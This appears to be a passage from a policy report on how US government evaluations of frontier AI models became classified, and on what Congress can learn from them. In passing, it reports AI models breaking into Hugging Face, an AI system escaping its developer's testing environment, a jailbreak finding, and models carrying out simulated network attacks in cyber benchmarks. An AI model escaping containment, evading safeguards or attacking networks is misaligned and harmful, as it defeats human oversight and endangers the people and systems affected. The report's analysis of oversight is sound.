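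The vulnerabilities process is closer in subject matter to AI evaluation than weapons testing is. When a model finds an unknown flaw during a government test, the government has probably discovered the kind of vulnerability the board reviews. If the flaw is in widely used software, there is a strong case for telling the software's maker, because anyone with a similar model might find it too. But the testers may include the NSA, which has its own uses for such flaws. A confidentiality clause in a developer's testing agreement could also become a reason to keep a flaw from the board, as the exemption for purchased flaws suggests.

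A yearly count modelled on section 3316a could cover how many models the government tested, how many reached the threshold for a covered frontier model, and how many flaws they found. Most of these numbers would be safe to publish, and legislators would know to ask questions if one rose sharply. But the counts would not have settled the disagreement over Mythos, because members needed an account of one particular test.

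The process may also struggle with the volume of flaws that AI finds. *After the Flood*, by Daniel and the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey (2026), argues that an "AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities" requires changes to how the government decides which flaws to keep. A 2026 proposal in Congress would extend the process to AI vulnerabilities. The board's work led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, and its procedure gives every agency five days to comment on each flaw. Officials could not give thousands of flaws that much attention without many more staff or a rule that settles ordinary cases automatically.

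## How US government evaluations of AI models became classified

Congress wrote neither of those laws with AI models in mind. The government began testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The first two, in August 2024, gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

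The institute published some results anyway. In December 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, its published evaluations concentrated on Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish research on these models, and CAISI presented its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models as a response to the plan.

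CAISI tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed and did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models on CAISI's combined measure. A legislator deciding whether to tighten controls on chip exports to China could use that figure, and CAISI had to test American models too in order to produce it.

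Four days later CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Experts from other agencies could take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that industry groups were supportive at first, and confirmed that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release.

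By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's list of the centre's news and publications includes only a handful of model assessments. Most of the testing was therefore out of public view before the June order, which gave classification a formal role and put a different agency in charge of the most sensitive testing.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access to their models before publication, but the White House abandoned it two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation.

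The final text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives three officials 60 days to set up the testing: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, but it does not lead the work. The process runs as follows:

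1. The officials develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The NSA director sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
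4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer. Steps 3 to 5 are voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

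The order provides for sharing the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It does not mention Congress, set a reporting date or require anyone to tell legislators when a model crosses the threshold. An agency may still choose to brief them, whereas the Pentagon's testing director has a legal duty to report. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

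The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. It does not classify the voluntary framework in steps 3 to 5, and it does not state whether the final verdict on a model is secret. It also does not specify who decides when sharing an assessment is appropriate. In his June letter, Budd read the order as giving that decision to the NSA director, but the text makes the director responsible only for the threshold.

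Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that national security staff can use the most advanced models widely. It also tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include joint testing. That creates a second setting where agencies may produce secret results about commercial models. The Research Service notes that Congress may oversee this work, and that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking needs.

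### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the President signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department used a separate export control authority to restrict access to two AI models. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the testing framework, says this took ninety minutes and that nobody had previously used this export control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

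The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way to get a model past its safeguards. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

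None of this contradicted the text of the order, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. But it weakens the idea that developers take part in testing voluntarily, since a developer that declines to show the government a model knows that the Commerce Department can still restrict the model. In one of their questions, the senators asked about changes to a model that officials request, "formally or informally", while raising the possibility of export controls.

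A finding about one model's safeguards interrupted a large business for 18 days. Legislators would need the technical evidence behind the finding to judge whether the interruption was proportionate.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal* report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials.

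The report linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute within the government over who should be responsible for the work. The order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both explanations could be true. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

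The pause did not last long for Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published joint results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had been released a week earlier, and its weights were not yet public.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good guide to how much evaluators can publish about hacking. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks that use known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

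The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These findings would help a legislator without explaining how to carry out an attack.

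NIST has since added an entry to its list on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, along with guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI in chemistry and the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). These documents describe how to test a model but do not report how any unreleased American model performed.

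Every model assessment on the list since June concerns a Chinese model. CAISI seldom published separate evaluations of American models before June either, so their absence since then does not establish that the June instruction now applies only to American models. The published reports include American models mainly for comparison, as in the Kimi K3 results. The public record therefore does not show how much of the pause is still in force.

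### A framework that is unclassified but unpublished

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not describe its contents. The official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted by Protect Democracy). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

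Companies saw the framework the next day, when the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Outsiders know about it mostly from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these people said that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, took part. The framework was also expected to set the terms of the 30-day access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and protection against insiders.

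If the reported definition is right, it differs from the order's in two ways. The order based the threshold on cyber capabilities alone, while "national security risks" could include biology or chemistry. The reported definition also excludes open models, which the order did not. The exclusion has some logic, because nobody can recall an open model's weights after release or confine them to trusted partners, but for the same reason a test before release is more valuable. Awkwardly, the exclusion also means that the framework covers most of the leading American models, which are mostly closed and about which CAISI publishes least, but not the Chinese models whose scores it publishes, which are open.

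The NSA is central to the programme. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the participants' names. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold. Within two weeks the White House science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing in them except redactions and the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but The Information reported that it did not produce the key documents either. As of early December 2026, the administration appears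 not to have published the framework or a list of participants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models have gone through the framework or whether any has met the threshold.

Congress had some leverage over a related programme, GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under section 2 of the order. The programme relies on a law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and that law was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Legislators could have demanded to see the programme's terms in exchange for extending the law. Protect Democracy, which is a litigant, says Congress was debating the extension without having seen those terms.

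### What legislators asked for

That summer, members of Congress addressed the secrecy in three letters. They made different requests, but none of them asked the evaluators to send Congress their classified test results.

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross, one of the officials who had reportedly ordered the pause, and asked that CAISI be free to publish. He copied the letter to the NSA director.

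The five senators wrote on 3 August to the Secretaries of State, Commerce and the Treasury and three White House officials. They asked for an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary". Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, each agency's role, whether outside experts can join the benchmarking, and how a company can appeal. A full answer would have explained how the government judges models but would not have included any model's results. The senators also argued that the executive must keep Congress fully informed when it uses powers Congress has delegated, such as export controls.

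Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked for the justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing documents about its agreements with companies. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat CCP propaganda, although its tasks under the Action Plan included studying this and publishing as appropriate.

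Khanna linked the silence to turnover in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns lost the top post in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Khanna wrote in one part of his letter that Fall had resigned and in another that he had been ousted. The turnover left CAISI in a poor position to argue with the White House about publication.

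Legislators learned more about AI risks that summer from the companies than from the government's evaluators. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, after its models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators that OpenAI had invited, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasted these disclosures with the government's silence about its own methods.

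The comparison is fair, though somewhat generous to the companies. OpenAI chose whom to invite, and the break-in was already public, so it had good reason to explain itself. A developer has much less reason to volunteer a bad result that nobody has heard of. Private briefings from companies have the same weakness, since legislators hear from the party being tested. Companies also had business to protect, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that they were pitching ideas to the administration to keep getting federal contracts. A report from the evaluators would let a committee check what the companies had told it.

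### The arguments over secrecy

The administration has not published a full defence of its secrecy, so the case for it has to be pieced together. Transcripts and scores against live networks could help attackers, and the NSA's tasks might also reveal its own techniques. Developers may stop handing over unreleased models if they expect the details to spread. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive model details and threat data could become targets for hackers. Copies sent to Congress carry the same risk, which is a reason to send committees findings without the model's technical details.

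Critics mostly object to keeping the framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that this was "baffling", because voluntary rules cannot work as regulation if they are secret. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to The Next Web, they argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, which had seen it, over smaller and open-source rivals, which mostly had not. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to powerful officials and companies are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also gave the administration's susceptibility to outside interests as one reason for distrust.

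Safety researchers complain that after the Hugging Face break-in they could not find out whether the government tests for that kind of behaviour, so they could not tell whether they were duplicating its work or filling a gap.

The five senators argued that customers will turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut off American ones under secret rules. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The timing is suggestive, but AI companies' share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have reacted more to the suspension itself than to the secrecy around it.

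The arguments for secrecy and the critics' demands mostly concern different information. The reasons for secrecy apply to attack transcripts, test tasks and live networks. The critics want the rules, the list of participants and the criteria, which the administration does not treat as classified. The two sides disagree mainly over the results for American models. UK AISI is a useful comparison because it published its findings on Mythos Preview and reports openly on how well models carry out attacks on simulated networks. No known harm has come from those publications, though such harm would be hard to detect.

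### What the law allows the government to keep secret

Officials can classify a test result from a "classified benchmarking process" only if it meets the general conditions in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. An authorised official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide errors, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

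Applied to AI testing, those rules give roughly these answers:

| Material | Can the government classify it? | Is it the company's confidential information? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that a model found in classified networks | Yes | No |
| Transcripts containing a new attack on widely used software | Probably | Partly, if they reveal how the model works |
| Tasks the NSA wrote for its benchmark | Yes, if they reveal its methods | No |
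| An American model's score on a public benchmark | Hard to justify after release | Possibly, before release |
| Model weights, training methods and launch dates | Not simply because a company shared them | Yes |
| The text of the August framework | The administration treats it as unclassified | Perhaps in places |

The score is the hardest case. An official could argue that it reveals how much the model would help an enemy, but would have to explain why a single model's score does more damage than the averages CAISI and the British institute have published for the best American models. Judges might never test that argument, because they usually defer to the executive about what would harm national security. The government cannot classify a developer's own tests merely because its evaluators found the same thing, so Anthropic could publish its results for a model while the NSA's stayed secret.

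Unclassified documents can still stay out of public hands, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts officials' internal deliberations as well as companies' secrets.

The executive generally cannot refuse to give Congress information just because it is classified or commercially confidential. The National Security Act requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The act also states that it does not authorise withholding information from the committees on the ground that sharing it with them would be an unauthorised disclosure. It does give the executive some discretion over how to inform them, so that it can protect sensitive sources and methods. A more serious gap is that an NSA test of a commercial product might not count as an intelligence activity, and CAISI is not an intelligence agency.

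The leading case on company secrets is *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), in which an oil company tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's confidential estimates of natural gas reserves. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the transfer because giving the data to a congressional committee was not the same as making it public. A developer's objection to CAISI sending a committee its evaluation would fail for the same reason.

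The executive could still claim a constitutional power to control the information, as both Presidents Bush did when they signed defence acts. When individual members ask for information, it can simply not answer. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that Congress's power to investigate belongs to each chamber and the committees it authorises, so agencies need not treat a single member's letter as an official demand, even if it comes from the senior minority member of a committee. Within months the White House promised to try to accommodate such requests, but it did not accept a legal duty to do so. Budd, Khanna and the five senators all wrote without the authority of a committee. To compel an answer, a committee would have to issue a subpoena, which normally needs the support of its chair or a majority of its members.

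## What enacted and proposed US laws tell Congress about AI evaluations

Congress can avoid needing a subpoena by passing a law that requires an agency to report, as it did for weapons tests. It has told the intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI systems they use, and several 2026 bills would require reports on related subjects. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give Congress the clearest right to a government assessment of one company's model, but only after the Commerce Secretary had ordered the company to suspend or restrict the model.

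### The fiscal 2026 intelligence act

Congress passed this act in December 2025. Section 6602 requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys or builds. In the joint explanatory statement, the Senate and House intelligence committees listed what they thought this should include at a minimum. Agencies should keep testing a system after they adopt it, including in real-world conditions, and record where its training data came from if that information is readily available. They should also decide in advance when to retrain a system or stop using it.

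The committees "direct" officials to act elsewhere in the statement, but here they say only that they "are of the view" that evaluation should include these steps. They also express their "sense" that agencies should try to evaluate a system's training data and model weights before adopting it. An agency that did neither would be ignoring advice, and it would need the developer's cooperation to evaluate a closed model's training data and weights.

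The statement sets deadlines for many reports and briefings, but none for the results of AI tests. The committees may have used the classified annex, which outsiders cannot read, to request those results. Section 6602 also covers only AI that the agencies buy or build. If the NSA tested an unreleased model under the June executive order and never acquired it, the section would not apply.

### The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027

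Title VII of S. 4615, the U.S. Senate bill that contains the current version of the secret budget schedule, has eleven sections on AI. The Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate about two weeks before the June order, so the bill does not mention the classified benchmarking process.

Section 704 would have the NSA's AI Security Center run a test-bed, a secure environment where researchers from companies and universities could study AI security at a subsidised price. If a developer agreed, they could test its model there before release. The NSA could restrict what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. It would have to share security guidance based on the tests with developers, but the section requires no report to Congress.

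Legislators would learn more from section 705, which would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report within 90 days of enactment and another every 180 days until October 2032. Each report would cover any "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year, including uses that executive policy classes as high-impact. For each use, the report would have to describe the testing so far, any further testing needed and whether the agencies can pay for it.

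So the committees could hear about a new use before it began. But an agency could comply by listing the tests it had run without giving the scores, because the section requires only a description of "test and evaluation activities". The NSA would not have to report on a model that it had tested for a developer but did not intend to use.

Section 708 is the closest parallel to the Mythos test. The agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, would run frontier models in isolated "sandbox" environments to look for weaknesses in intelligence systems. It would have to brief the intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment, or sooner if it finished early. Since it could wait 90 days before starting, the briefing might cover only three months of work. The section does not require a written report.

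Section 710 deals with the vulnerabilities equities process, through which agencies decide whether to disclose software flaws. The NSA's director would have 90 days to assess whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, such as ways to steal a model or get round its safeguards, and to report to the intelligence committees. If the process can't handle them and the director finds that they deserve review, the NSA would have to set up a way to review them within another 30 days. The jailbreak finding that reportedly led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would fit the section's definition of an AI weakness.

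The director would also brief the committees on how many flaws AI finds in other software, how those flaws affect the process, and whether attackers' use of AI changes the case for disclosure. The director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, but not CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The report and the briefing would each happen once, and neither would have to describe a test of any particular model.

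Other sections of the title contain stronger duties. Under section 709, the Commerce Secretary could not license an export of American model weights or advanced AI chips until at least 90 days after the intelligence committees received a written assessment of the risks. Full production of a weapon similarly has to wait for a report from the Pentagon's tester. Section 711 would restrict the agencies' use of models that courts or officials have linked to sexual abuse images. An agency head who waived the restriction would have seven days to notify the intelligence committees. But the bill would not require the NSA to notify anyone in Congress if it found that a model had crossed the government's hacking threshold.

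Section 701 of the bill would also set up a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA gives AI developers intelligence about foreign threats to their systems. The NSA would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of that material, which could include summaries that can be safely separated from the secret text. The same techniques would help it write reports for legislators outside the intelligence committees, but the bill applies them only to companies.

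### The defence bills

The Senate's intelligence bill may depend on the defence authorisation act, which carried the previous year's intelligence act into law, and this makes it vulnerable to disputes unrelated to AI. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House Republicans also arranged to attach a voting bill that had already stalled in the Senate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a version that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

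If the authorisation bills fail, legislators could use the defence appropriations bill for fiscal 2027, which provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Appropriators could use the bill's classified annex to tell the NSA to report its AI results. They could also make some of the NSA's funding depend on those reports, as they made funding depend on notices about proxy forces in fiscal 2016.

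In October, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on the Pentagon's use of commercial frontier models, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes what they would have to report to the Pentagon:

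- who has access to their model weights, and how they protect them
- past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted
- thefts of model weights and similar incidents, within 72 hours of discovery
- serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model, within seven days of finding that the problem is material

At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete. The Pentagon would learn a good deal from the companies' reports, but it would still need its own tests to check them. The bill could also fail to cover a developer whose models the government tests but the Pentagon does not buy. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, but left out Anthropic, the developer of Mythos.

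### A legal basis for CAISI

The Commerce Secretary gave CAISI its present form and could presumably reorganise it again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft dated 16 June, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The draft would authorise $20 million a year and close the centre after five years unless Congress renewed it.

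Under the draft, the centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers and carry out "classified and unclassified evaluations" of risks to national or economic security. It would assess American models and those of foreign adversaries. It would have to publish its definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days, whereas the threshold under the June order is secret.

Under the draft, the centre's director "may" release any of the evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A director who wanted to publish could cite that clause, but it would not stop the White House from repeating its reported instruction of June, because the draft does not protect a director who refuses such an order.

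Anything a developer gave the centre would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the centre could make it public only with the developer's consent. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. Under the *Ashland Oil* ruling, these rules would not prevent the centre from showing its findings to a committee, which could still respond with new legislation.

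But the centre would not have to show a committee any particular evaluation. The Commerce Secretary would send the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee a yearly report, due within 90 days of the President's budget. It would cover the centre's funding, staffing gaps and goals, compare American models with foreign ones, and describe new AI capabilities that might affect national security. An official could write all of this without naming an American model that had done badly in a test. The draft also does not provide for a classified annex, so the report might omit classified findings.

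The draft also lets CAISI's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. Unlike the Pentagon's testing director, CAISI's director would not have to send Congress the same report.

### Private auditors and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on private auditors. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. For them, audits would work like this:

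1. The developer hires an auditor that holds a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
2. The auditor gets access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and judges whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risks well enough.
3. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the auditor has seven days to report that too.
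4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and explains the redactions.

The bill gives CAISI no role in this. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the Pentagon's testing director needs the Senate's consent.

The auditors would send their report to the developer and the government at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, but congressional committees are not among the recipients. Members of Congress would have to rely on the redacted public copy or ask the Under Secretary for more.

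From 2028, the bill would give Congress a yearly "anonymized and aggregated" summary of safety incidents. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited an AI system's escape that week from its developer's testing environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A developer would have to report a serious loss of control to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, but Congress could wait up to a year for the summary, which would not name the company.

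Congress would receive much more under Section 8, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Within three days of issuing an order, the Secretary would have to send four congressional committees the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment of the model. The submission would have to be unclassified as far as practicable but could include a classified annex.

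Legislators had no such technical assessment when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Under the bill, the Secretary could still issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, without one. A final order would require an assessment only if the Secretary had already published methods for making one, which gives the department a reason not to publish them.

It is also uncertain whether section 8 would have applied in June. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If such a risk had been the reason for the 12 June suspension, the four committees would have received the department's explanation by 15 June. But the reported jailbreak finding may not have met the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk. For a lesser danger, the department could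 still use export controls, and section 8 would not require it to tell the committees anything.

The bill would reveal little about the government's own testing of models before their release. A developer would have to publish the results of its risk assessments when it deployed a new frontier model, but giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it would not count as deployment. If a deployment were confidential on national security grounds, the developer could send the results to the Under Secretary and delay publication.

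### Who would receive what

The table compares the provisions that come closest to AI evaluation.

| Provision | Who evaluates | What Congress receives | Form and timing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 6602 | Intelligence agencies, for AI they buy or build | No test results under the public explanatory statement | No reporting deadline in the statement | The committees' advice on testing |
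| S. 4615, section 704 | Researchers and agencies using the NSA's test-bed | No required report | None | Researchers' findings, without protected details |
| S. 4615, section 705 | Intelligence agencies, for planned new uses | A description of testing, for the intelligence committees | Classified; within 90 days, then every 180 days | No required publication |
| S. 4615, section 708 | The intelligence agencies' research arm | Findings, for the intelligence committees | Briefing within 180 days | No required publication |
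| S. 4615, section 710 | The NSA, reviewing how agencies handle flaws | An account of the process, for the intelligence committees | Report and briefing within 90 days | No required publication |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | AI contractors, reporting on themselves | The reports described go to the Pentagon | Certification every 90 days; faster incident reports | Unclear |
| Draft AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | A general report, for House Science and Senate Commerce | Yearly; no form specified | Evaluations that the director chooses to release |
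| FRONTIER Act, audits | Licensed private auditors | Anonymised incident summaries, but no audit reports | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 at the latest | Redacted audit reports |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The Commerce Department | The order, reasons and any technical assessment, for four committees | Within three days; classified annex allowed | Final orders, with redactions |

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. These are the last steps reported for each:

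| Bill | Last reported step |
|---|---|
| S. 4615 | Reached the Senate calendar on 20 May |
| House defence authorisation bill | Passed the House on 22 July |
| Senate defence authorisation bill, S. 4784 | Passed the Armed Services Committee; Democrats blocked it on the floor in July |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed in the Senate by early October |
| Draft AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft of 16 June, with no sponsor or bill number |
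| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July |

In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Why the committees differ

The recipients differ because Congress divides oversight among committees. The NSA is both a Pentagon agency and an intelligence agency, so it answers to the defence and intelligence committees, which also write the classified annexes. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and answers to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which do not write those annexes.

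If Congress passed S. 4615 and the draft on CAISI as they stand, no committee would be sure of getting both the NSA's and CAISI's test results. The intelligence committees would receive whatever the NSA had to report about AI, and the Science and Commerce committees would receive CAISI's general report. If both agencies tested the same American model, the intelligence committees might learn that it had broken into classified networks, while the Science and Commerce committees might learn only how American models in general compared with Chinese ones.

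The committees most likely to hear about a dangerous result would not normally write rules for AI companies. The intelligence committees can direct the NSA and cut its budget, but a bill requiring tests before a commercial release would more naturally go to the Commerce committees. Warner could tell the Banking Committee about the Mythos result because he also sat on the Intelligence Committee.

Shared membership helps only by chance, because the Senate reserves no Intelligence Committee seats for members of its Commerce Committee, and the House reserves none for members of its Science Committee. Senate Resolution 400 reserves seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, and the House has a similar rule. The appropriations committees fund both the NSA and CAISI, but the NSA falls under the defence subcommittee and CAISI under the one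 that covers the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act would widen the split by sending its emergency notices to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both Judiciary committees. The intelligence committees would not be on the list, even if the NSA had supplied the evidence, and neither would the House Science Committee, which oversees CAISI. The June order also gave the Treasury and CISA leading roles in the testing, but none of the reports on AI evaluation in these bills would go specifically to the committees that oversee those two agencies.

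Congress could fix much of this by changing the lists of recipients. Section 801 of S. 4615 adds the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers to the recipients of State Department notices about staff leaving posts abroad. Section 622, on intelligence sharing with Israel, sends reports to the intelligence committees, and also to the defence committees if the reports involve Pentagon information. A similar clause could send any NSA report that concerns a commercial AI model to the Commerce and Science committees.

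## How a classified annex for AI evaluations would work

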